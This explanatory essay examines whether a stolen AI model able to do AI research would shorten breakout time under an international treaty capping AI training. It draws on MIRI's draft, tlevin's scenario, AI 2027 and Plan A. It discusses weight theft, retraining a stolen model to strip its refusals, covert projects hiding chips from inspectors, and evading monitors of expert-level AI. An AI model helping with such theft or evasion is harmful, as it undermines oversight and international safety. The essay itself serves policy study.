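# Would a stolen AI model that can do AI research speed up a breakout from an AI treaty?

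## Breakout from an AI treaty and what a stolen model contains

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would stop AI systems from becoming more capable, or stop developers from training them with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit in such an agreement is its ceiling. Breakout, a term from arms control, is a party's move from AI below the ceiling to AI above it, and breakout time is how long that move takes. An agreement protects its members only if a breakout takes long enough for the others to notice and respond. A model that can do AI research might shorten that time, and whoever steals one gets its abilities without paying to develop it.

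No treaty of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). They announced no cap on AI training or capability.

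### Two kinds of ceiling

An agreement can limit capability, by forbidding AI above some level of skill, or training compute, by forbidding training runs above some size. The parties' main worry is capability, but nobody can measure it before a model exists or predict the scale of training at which a dangerous ability will appear. Compute is easier to police because it comes from expensive, specialised chips and a developer can estimate the total for a run before starting it. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

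A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that favours a long halt to the development of more capable general AI, has both kinds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) first prohibits every party from developing, by any means, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It then sets numerical limits, which are the part that inspectors could enforce. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and a smaller one needs neither. Post-training, the further training that makes an already trained model a better reasoner or a more useful agent, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

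A hardware rule would also require anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to move it into a facility that inspectors monitor, which is much stricter than requiring them to register it. Other chips count by their H100 equivalent (H100e). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size.

These limits are low by the standards of current AI. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by MIRI's count developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit deliberately, because nobody knows where the danger begins and setting it too high could be catastrophic. Their draft bans new training above the limit but lets people keep using existing models. When it took effect, many models trained with more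 compute than the limit allows would still be running legally in data centres, and a thief would presumably target one of those.

Other proposals would allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify a training limit: MIRI's, Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button", Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

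| Proposal | Training banned above | Training monitored or licensed above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

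The lowest ban, MIRI's, starts at 10^24 FLOP and the highest at 10^27, so breaching them would take very different amounts of effort. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets 40% of that, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month but take 79 years to reach 10^27. A modest cluster could therefore breach MIRI's ceiling quickly, though the resulting model might be no better than models already in lawful use. Breaching the higher ceiling takes a huge cluster or much better methods, but everyone under it, including cheats, may lawfully build far stronger models to start from.

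### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers made breakout time widely known as a way to measure an agreement. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The negotiators wanted to lengthen that to at least a year, so they had Iran remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, cut its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and enrich no further than 3.67%. Building a working weapon would have taken longer than a year, because the estimate covered only producing the uranium.

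An analyst can calculate the breakout time for uranium with some confidence from the number of centrifuges, their efficiency and the size of the stockpile. For an AI project, the length of a training run can be calculated in a similar way from the number and speed of its chips. But the project also needs time to discover better methods, which has no good counterpart in enrichment, so estimating its breakout time also requires a forecast of research progress.

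Scher and colleagues also use the term when answering the objection that their draft is too lenient because it lets existing chips survive. A country that cheated could move fast with those chips, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties had dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time to keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely on verification and the political will to enforce the treaty.

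A breakout can be covert or open. In a covert breakout, a party stays in the agreement and runs a hidden programme on undeclared chips, whose number outsiders can only estimate. It has fewer chips than it would in the open, but the other parties do not start to respond until they find the programme. An open breakout begins when a state leaves the agreement or expels the inspectors. The state can then use every chip on its territory, but everyone knows about the breakout from the first day. MIRI's draft sets a 12-month notice period for withdrawal, during which the other parties may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A state leaving to build superintelligence would therefore have a strong reason to skip the notice.

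### Chips, methods and a training run

Developers get more capable AI in two ways: they use more computing power, or they find algorithms that get more out of the same power. A simple way to put the two together is to multiply them:

effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency of the methods

Doubling efficiency is then worth as much as doubling the FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The same work estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training because, with a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP and unrestricted research, the best model anyone could lawfully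 train would improve every year.

A project that wants to break out therefore needs chips, methods good enough for the chips it has, and time for the training run. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s and wants a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP with known methods. Training alone would take about eight years. If it first finds methods ten times as efficient, the run takes about nine and a half months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as it has historically, a tenfold gain takes 2.1 years of research, so the whole breakout takes a little under three years. The project would probably take longer, since the historical rate comes from a whole field of researchers with far more chips.

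In such a breakout, a thief might start with a model near one milestone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aim for another. The first, the Automated Coder, is AI that fully automates the coding in AI research. The second, TED-AI (short for top-expert-dominating AI), surpasses the best human experts in every field. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone builds general AI that can automate AI research. They write that once such a system exists, rules on training will not be enough and governments will also have to control how people run models.

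### What a thief takes away

A trained model consists of its weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts the files that store the weights in the terabyte range and calls copying them trivial for someone with unthrottled access. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours to move over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection and would fit on a portable drive.

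A thief with the file, compatible software and enough chips can run the model indefinitely, in as many copies as the chips will support. The developer cannot monitor how the thief uses the model, refuse a request or cut off access. The thief can also retrain the model, for instance to remove its refusals or specialise it in AI research. But the thief does not get more chips, the know-how of the people who built the model, or the developer's next model unless it steals that too.

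Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a ceiling on training may not prevent the use of a stolen model. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.28 terabytes, which is just enough to run a stolen model with a one-terabyte file. The cluster could not do much training, since 10^24 FLOP would take it about five years at the same 40% of peak speed.

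Stopping a determined state from stealing weights is hard. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable espionage services, which have a thousand or more staff and run operations lasting years. Their lead author, Sella Nevo, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights through it.

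No theft of weights from a leading American developer appears to have become public. The known leaks involved models that were not the best of their day. In March 2023 someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta was then sending only to approved researchers, and in early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. The lack of a larger public case is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent spy service would not announce its success, and a developer might never notice the copy or might keep quiet about it.

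Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, differs from theft because it produces an imitation, which may be a good one, rather than a copy of the original. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of OpenAI's models.

### Faster research and faster progress

If the theft succeeds and the model is good at AI research, how much sooner the breakout ends depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. The labour speedup is how many times faster the thinking, coding and analysis get done. The progress speedup is how many times faster the methods, and so the AI, improve. The progress speedup is usually smaller, because researchers have to test their ideas by training and measuring models, which takes chips and time however fast the thinking is done.

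A research team might work in ten-day cycles, with four days of labour followed by six days of waiting for experiments to run. If a stolen model did the labour ten times faster, the labour would take 0.4 days, but the experiments would still take six, so the cycle would last 6.4 days. A labour speedup of 10 would therefore give a progress speedup of only about 1.6. Even a model that did the labour instantly could not raise the progress speedup above 1.7.

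For the project with 10,000 H100s, a progress speedup of 1.6 cuts the research from 2.1 years to about 1.3, and the whole breakout from nearly three years to a little over two. If progress had sped up tenfold, as labour did, the research would have taken two and a half months and the breakout about one year. Much of the disagreement over stolen models lies between those two breakout times. The ten-day cycle assumes that faster labour leaves the experiments unchanged, but a team with much more labour might design smaller experiments or choose better ones. It also doesn't account for where the chips come from, or for the final training run, which takes nine and a half months in both cases.

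## The case that a stolen research model cuts breakout time sharply

AI developers already use their models to build the next ones. The models write code for experiments, improve the training process and let researchers try ideas they wouldn't otherwise have time for. People who worry most about theft expect this help to compound. If each better model helps more than the last, progress would speed up as AI approaches a dangerous level. A treaty ceiling would stop everyone before that level, so whoever stole a model from just below the ceiling would have only the fastest stage of development left.

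Suppose the development of dangerous AI has five stages, and each would take researchers a year without help from AI. If the models available at the start of each stage speed up progress by factors of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, the stages take 12, 10, 8, 6 and 3 months. A treaty ceiling at 80% of the way then leaves a breakout time of only three months, compared with nine months at 60% and 17 months at 40%. A group whose own best model is at 40% would save 14 months by stealing one at 80%.

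A better AI model speeds up research, whereas a bigger uranium stockpile never made Iran's centrifuges spin faster. A country with half the weapons-grade uranium it needs for a bomb has to do as much work for the second half as it did for the first. The last stage of enrichment is quick, though, because getting from natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade. That is one reason the Iran deal capped enrichment as low as 3.67%.

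### How low the ceiling would have to be

If progress does speed up like this, a ceiling just below the danger level is much too high. One advocate of a pause proposed in September 2026 that negotiators work backwards, as they did with Iran. They would first decide how much time they need, then set the ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would take at least that long to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons.

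The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years. One year might be enough for governments to react, but forecasts of AI progress are so uncertain that negotiators should leave a wide margin. An agreement designed to give three years might give only one, which the author would much prefer to an agreement designed to give one year that gives only four months.

The same author thought that self-improving AI was only one to two years away at the current pace. On that view, the best existing models are already too capable to keep, and the proposal would have developers destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 so that nobody could steal them. But nobody can recall open-weight models, which anyone may download, and the author estimated that the best of those were six to eight months behind the leading models. Adding that lag to the one to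 two years gives 18 to 32 months, so destroying the leading models might not reach the target even at the upper end.

Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. The author suggests that a pause that permits a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips per owner. The limit on model strength would also change. For example, if someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority running the pause might order the strongest permitted model destroyed and fall back to the one before it.

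The forecast of one to two years is for an industry with all its present chips and staff. A covert project would have far fewer of both and would presumably take longer, but the author doesn't estimate how much longer. The proposal therefore gives a good reason to set the ceiling by breakout time, but it doesn't show that a small group could make the remaining progress quickly.

### A rival with a fifth of the chips

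tlevin, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI safety, worked through a theft with numbers. tlevin was worried about any model that could lead to much more than human-level ability within about 12 months, by improving the training of its successors. It was "very important", tlevin wrote, that nobody steal such a model, because several rivals would then be under enormous pressure to rush.

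In the scenario, a company or country called X has a model that automates 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, X could use it to train a much better model in four months, then use that one to train something close to superintelligence in another four. A rival, Y, gets the first model's weights. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take it five times as long, or 20 months. Without the weights, Y would have needed about 18 months to build a similar model.

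If a treaty held X at its current model, Y's breakout time would be the time it needs to reach superintelligence, which would be 40 months with the stolen weights and 58 without them. The theft would save Y 18 months, which is a serious reduction but a bit less than a third of the total.

The cut looks much sharper at the pessimistic end of tlevin's ranges, which a cautious government would use. X doesn't know how long each step really takes, and tlevin supposes that it must allow for the shortest times. With the stolen model, Y could then succeed in about ten months. Without it, Y would first need at least 12 months to build the model, which brings the total to about 22. tlevin uses five months instead of ten, which would give 17 without the theft, but five is the low estimate for only one of the scenario's two steps. The theft therefore removes more than half of the time X can rely on,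 and the other members of an agreement might react as if breakout were months away, even if the thief really needed years.

All of this depends on Y having a fifth of X's chips. tlevin assumes that speed is proportional to computing power, so a thief with a hundredth of X's chips would take 33 years for each step. tlevin concedes that if getting from automated research to catastrophe takes "a ton of compute", then "model theft is less of a factor." The scenario is a strong argument for keeping such a model from a major rival, but on its own assumptions a thief with few chips would make almost no progress.

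### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a theft in much more detail. Published by the AI Futures Project, it is a forecast written as a narrative about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, which becomes the centre of a national project. It measures the help from AI as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The figure includes the time experiments take, so it is a progress speedup.

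In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes AI research progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and a thief would gain nearly as much. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since the company would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore decide to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1. By January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace of progress, and China steals it in February.

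Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar point about timing in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that GPT-4's weights hardly mattered and that the weights to protect were those of far stronger future models. Under a treaty with a ceiling, however, the best permitted model might stay the best for years. Spies would have plenty of time to try to steal it and no reason to wait for a better one, and defenders would have to protect the same weights for as long as the treaty lasted.

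DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running on its own chips, which come from different makers and are hard to use together. Agent-2 is good at fixing this, and within a month or so the Chinese project gets nearly as much use out of each chip as the Americans do. A covert project with a mix of smuggled and older chips might benefit in the same way.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, gives the multipliers before and after the theft:

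| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain | 75% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

DeepCent's research speed multiplier rises from 1.5 to 4 in the four months around the theft, and to 10 four months later. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. If it had stayed that far behind, its AI in August 2027 would have resembled OpenBrain's in February, with a multiplier of about 3 instead of 10. On this rough comparison, the theft and the algorithmic secrets that Chinese spies also passed on made DeepCent's research about three times as fast as it would have been. This is the clearest estimate of a theft's effect that anyone on this side of the debate has given.

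But the stolen model doesn't help DeepCent keep up with OpenBrain for long. DeepCent reaches 80% of OpenBrain's multiplier in April and falls to 20% by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace in August mainly to "the compute deficit", when OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and all of China has 10%.

Even so, DeepCent has a huge number of chips. Its main site has 2 million H100e when it steals Agent-2 and 5 million by August. The 2 million is 200 times as many as the 10,000-chip project in the earlier example has, and 125,000 times the size at which MIRI's draft would require monitoring. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projects a world total of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be 0.01% of the total.

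DeepCent also has no treaty to evade, so its position is closest to that of a great power in an open breakout. *AI 2027* is a fair illustration of how much a theft could matter in that case. It has little relevance to a covert project, because nobody in the story tries to run Agent-2 on a few thousand chips, and a multiplier of 4 or 10 depends on having enough computing power for both the AI researchers and their experiments.

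### Doing without a research workforce

A covert project would struggle to hire researchers as well as to get chips. Good AI researchers are scarce, other governments know who many of them are, and every recruit might reveal the project. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that thieves could use stolen AI to build more powerful systems "without needing to build up a talented workforce of human researchers". This may be the most important way theft would help a small group. A model that did the work of hundreds of researchers would let a project hire fewer people, which would lower the chance of a leak.

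Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, also warns that a stolen model might keep improving after the theft. It could find better algorithms, which would make it better at finding still more, or it could write its own training data, learn from it and then write better data. Clymer and colleagues call these routes "speculative hypotheses" and say they are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement.

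They define the danger point as the point when AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They add that AI may never reach this point.

"Little" computing power here means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. For a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 10^27 FLOP. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, doing that much computing in a year would take about 80,000 H100s. An AI system could therefore meet the definition and still be useless to a thief with 1,000 chips, though it might also need far less computing power than the limit.

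### How much security a tenfold speedup would call for

Some people who take the feedback argument seriously use it to argue for strict security requirements. One user, replying to Logan's *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong post written in reaction to OpenAI's o3 model, thought the post paid too little attention to theft. The user argued that once AI speeds up AI research tenfold, developers need the highest of RAND's five security levels, which the user took to mean that even a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to steal the weights within two years. Soon afterwards, the user argued, developers would need the same protection for their algorithmic secrets.

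The user also conceded that security against states might not be the top priority if only research labour went ten times faster and other things held progress back, as experiments do in the ten-day research cycle described earlier. Even then, the user wanted the highest level of security, because a tenfold increase in research labour would be extreme by any standard.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could protect a file in daily use from a determined state for two years, and thought the measures needed would more or less shut a developer down. Hashim's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* (2026) quotes similar remarks by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said that keeping weights from nation states would take "extreme" measures that seem incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed. In a poll that Dean reports from a security workshop in November 2024,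 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American company's weights before 2030. The group was small and self-selected, but the result fits with what the developers themselves say.

A treaty might make a model's weights easier to protect, since a developer under a ceiling no longer has to move fast. But the developer would still have to run copies in many data centres to give customers access. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026), though written by forecasters who place more emphasis on chips, says leaked weights would "greatly accelerate covert projects" but would not necessarily destroy an agreement. It expects that protecting the weights will become necessary once AI matches the best human experts.

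### How much of the argument rests on evidence

Developers use AI to build AI, and newer models can do much more of the work than older ones could. The resulting speedup is harder to measure. The claim that the last stretch will be the quickest is a forecast about AI that doesn't exist yet, and it holds only if the help from AI grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. If the last of the five stretches would take four years without AI instead of one, a fourfold speedup would still leave it at 12 months, as long as the first stretch. Anyone who sets a ceiling has to guess whether the last stretch will be that slow or quicker, and the cautious choice is to assume the shorter time.

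Diminishing returns might not set in soon enough to prevent a breakout. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a multiplier of 100 wouldn't last, because researchers would soon use up the available improvements. In their example, the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves five to ten times within weeks or months, then levels off. Five halvings make training 32 times as efficient, and ten make it about 1,000 times as efficient. The project with 10,000 chips needed only a tenfold gain, so if a thief could get progress like that at all, it might finish its breakout before the returns ran out.

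The weakest step in the argument is inferring the thief's speed from the developer's. In the example with five stretches, the last one takes three months for a developer with a leading model and many chips. A thief gets the model but not the chips. Even in *AI 2027*, by mid-2027 OpenBrain uses about four times as much computing power on experiments as on running the AI researchers that design them. If experiments set the pace, a thief's AI researchers might be excellent but spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

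Someone who replied to tlevin raised this problem, arguing that a small group would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power to do anything dangerous with a stolen model, and would find it hard to hide. Another reply contains the worried side's best answer. An AI that could do most AI research would quickly find ways to train models with less computing power and to fit the same abilities into a smaller model. The thief would then need fewer chips for the next step, and the shortage would ease as the research went on. But the stolen model would have to find those savings using only the chips the thief already has.

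## The case that a thief with few chips gains little

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since worked out what a hidden programme could do under a treaty, and thinks it would probably have too few chips to succeed. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, is also a year-by-year scenario, but it describes what the group recommends rather than what it expects to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, called Plan A, to stop racing each other, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

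Under Plan A, both countries raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario, so the account is sympathetic. A covert project would be trying to get past the ceiling to TED-AI while everyone else waited.

### Methods leak and chips don't

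Governments can't easily stop a new training method from spreading, because researchers can remember it, publish it or take it to their next job. If legal developers find better methods, a covert project will probably get them too. But chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship, power and cool, so the project gains nothing when someone else builds a data centre.

Plan A therefore holds back new methods and lets permitted AI improve mainly through larger training runs. Suppose a covert project can do a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and a dangerous capability takes 10^30 FLOP with the methods available when the deal starts. The project falls short by a factor of 1,000. If legal developers find methods ten times as efficient and those methods leak, the gap shrinks to a factor of 100. If the developers build ten times as many chips instead, their models improve by about as much,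 but the project's gap stays at 1,000.

The plan also requires developers to publish all their AI research, so a covert project would get every permitted method free. The group accepts this partly because companies have less reason to fund research if they have to share what they discover. That probably wouldn't slow research enough on its own. According to a participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, agreed in a podcast that most of the slowdown in methods would have to come from regulation.

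### How many chips could stay hidden

The argument also depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips. Only a few companies, among them Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could trace most of the rest through sales records, and Astral Codex Ten puts the share they would find at 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, similarly say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. New chips would go straight from the factories to monitored sites.

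The AI Futures Project estimates that China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power hidden when the deal starts, without having given the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The group has 80% confidence in that range, assuming that China begins diverting computing power a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

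Some of the group's other figures are chip counts. The table puts these on the same scale as the rest using the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| Estimate of hidden computing power | H100e | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the group's range | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Group's median, before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
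| High end of the group's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips that inspectors miss, in Alexander's account | 3 million | 1.5% |

The median of 1.5 million is what a project might obtain, before accounting for the chance that it is discovered. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses a figure of 500,000. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's range, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

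The group also says that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading developers had before the deal. If the project had 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e, a leading developer would have had 15 million to 45 million. The gap is much wider between the project and the whole field, because about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the smaller project has. The thirtyfold gap is more useful for judging how long a project would take to repeat what one leading company could have done.

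Even the smaller project, with 500,000 H100s, would have 50 times as many chips as the 10,000-chip example used earlier. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach MIRI's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half, and the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in about two months. The group still expects the project to be slow, because it would have to do years of research to reach TED-AI and would be short of chips for that research too.

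These estimates are for China, which makes its own chips and would have a year to prepare. A small state or a private group would probably have far less computing power. With 1,000 H100s, it would have a five-hundredth as much as the project in the scenario, and the argument from scarce chips would be much stronger.

### The smuggling record

Smuggling provides a rough check on these numbers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still moved a median of 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

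Epoch, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say disappeared or went to China, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method started from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, which are fairly close given how little anyone knows about the trade.

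The median of 660,000 was about 3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. If China could hide 3% of the 200 million H100e in the 2029 scenario, it would have 6 million, four times the group's median. The existing smuggled chips alone would be 0.33% of the 2029 stock, within Plan A's range.

The 3% probably overstates what China could hide from a treaty. Smugglers had to get chips past American export controls, but once the chips were in China, where selling them is legal, nobody had to hide them from foreign inspectors. Many of them may be in ordinary commercial data centres, which China would have to declare under Plan A. A project that left them undeclared would need to hide them and their power supply for years.

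Smuggled chips are also the hardest to trace through sales records, because the records name the wrong buyer. Even Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 is above the low end of the group's range, which is 200,000 hidden H100e in 2029. For China to have that few, inspectors would have to find some of the chips already smuggled, or many of them would have to stop working. Epoch's evidence makes the low end look doubtful, but it is consistent with a project of 500,000 or 1.5 million.

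The larger project would still be hard to hide. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of China's total stock, one from counting chips and the other from the compute that Chinese AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e. A hidden project with 1.5 million would have had more than half of that, though the share would be smaller by 2029, when China should have many more chips.

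### A decade of work in secret

Alexander writes that, by the group's calculation, a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The deal in the scenario lasts about 11 years, so the margin may be small. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish its work by 2040 instead of holding AI at the same level indefinitely.

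A decade is less time than the chip shortage alone might suggest. The scenario has superintelligence arriving about a year after 2029 if there is no deal. If research speed were proportional to computing power, as tlevin assumed, a project with a thirtieth of a leading developer's chips would take 30 years to do what the developer could do in one. The group therefore seems to have allowed for some help from leaked methods, or for research slowing by less than a factor of 30.

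The group puts the chance that a covert project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%. The other 90% includes the chance that the project is discovered as well as the chance that it has too few chips. For example, a 30% chance of reaching TED-AI in time, combined with a one-in-three chance of avoiding discovery, would give the same 10%. If the estimate is low largely because of detection, a government that relied on the chip shortage and cut back on inspections would face a much higher risk.

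Worn-out chips might also stop a hidden project. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thought that most GPUs, the type of chip used for AI, break after about five years of use. A ten-year project would then have to replace its whole stock at least once, and the new chips would come from factories under inspection.

The group concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting because its chance of success is low. One reader replied that China might attempt it anyway, because signing the deal would slow American developers down whether or not the covert project succeeded. A government might therefore think it had little to lose by trying. This argument has some merit, but it leaves out what a government would lose if it got caught.

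### The estimate seems to leave out stolen weights

The 10% seems to describe a project that has not stolen the best permitted model. The group explained the figure with three reasons for expecting failure. The project would struggle to stay hidden, it would have few chips, and it would find it very hard to use legal, expert-level AI for its research because monitors would notice. A project with its own copy of the weights wouldn't have the third problem, since it could run the model unmonitored on its hidden chips.

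Plan A tries to prevent the theft instead. In Astral Codex Ten's account, AI runs in guarded data centres with connections so limited that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for portable drives. To make copying the two-terabyte file in the earlier example take 20 years, the connection would have to be limited to about three kilobytes a second. A data centre with many customers would send out far more than that, so guards would also have to check what data was leaving.

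If the theft succeeded, it would undo much of the benefit of making progress through chips. A covert project can't copy a rival's data centre, but a trained model contains the results of all the computing that went into it. A project with 500,000 H100s would need about 19 months to train a model using 10^28 FLOP. If it could steal one instead, it would need only enough chips to run it.

The thief's gain also depends on when the model is stolen. A model stolen in 2030 might be good at coding but far from TED-AI, while one stolen in 2037 might already match the best human experts, so the thief would only need to get from there to AI that surpasses them. The group's own *Transparency Plan* expects leaked weights to speed up covert projects greatly, so a thief's chance should be higher than 10%. How much higher depends on whether AIs that do expert-level research can make up for the experiments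 the thief lacks the chips to run.

The group also assumes that the deal starts about a year before the Automated Coder, and it would worry much more about covert projects if the deal started later.

### Banned methods and better designs

Under Plan A, a secret project could still rediscover the methods that everyone else had agreed not to develop, but the AI Futures Project says that one with few chips would do so slowly. As an illustration, one of the group's members imagined a covert project with about 100,000 GPUs that made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. At the historical rate of threefold a year, the whole field would make its methods about 59,000 times as efficient in ten years.

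But making its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient would be enough to matter. If the project with 500,000 H100e achieved a 30-fold gain, it could train a model as good as one that a leading developer with 30 times as many chips could have trained before the deal. That gain would have taken ten years, and the project would still need to go further to reach TED-AI. In the member's illustration, the project is by then a few years from automating AI research and might reach superintelligence a few years after that.

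The project might get further with leaked methods than with its own. Another participant doubted that officials could slow legal research by more than half, and imagined regulators missing an advance because the published paper was too vague, the change looked harmless and world leaders had other things to argue about. At half the historical rate, methods would become about 420 times as efficient over the deal's 11 years. If all of those gains leaked, they would more than make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips. Plan A's case against covert projects therefore relies heavily on regulators doing better than this critic expects.

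A project might also find a completely different design that needs far less computing power. One critic gave the example of the human brain, assuming it does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, which is similar to the peak speed of an H100. By this measure, the median covert project would have enough computing power for 1.5 million brains, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter if the project knew how to match the brain's efficiency.

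The group replied that such sudden jumps are rare, especially ones that work with far less computing power than leading developers use. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. The member who answered would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the search effort. This answer is reasonable for a covert project staffed by people, but a stolen model that could do the work of thousands of researchers would greatly increase that effort, at least on the parts of the search that don't need large experiments.

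Other participants thought the danger went beyond covert projects. One wanted to restrict publication of advances in machine learning, because someone might publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asked how that would help if American and Chinese officials still watched each other's research, since both governments would learn the method and could use it in secret. The first agreed that this would be very bad, but preferred it to everyone having the method. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the problem could also arise more slowly, as ordinary improvements in chips and methods eventually make dangerous AI possible with the computers in a university laboratory. No inspector could then be sure of finding every project.

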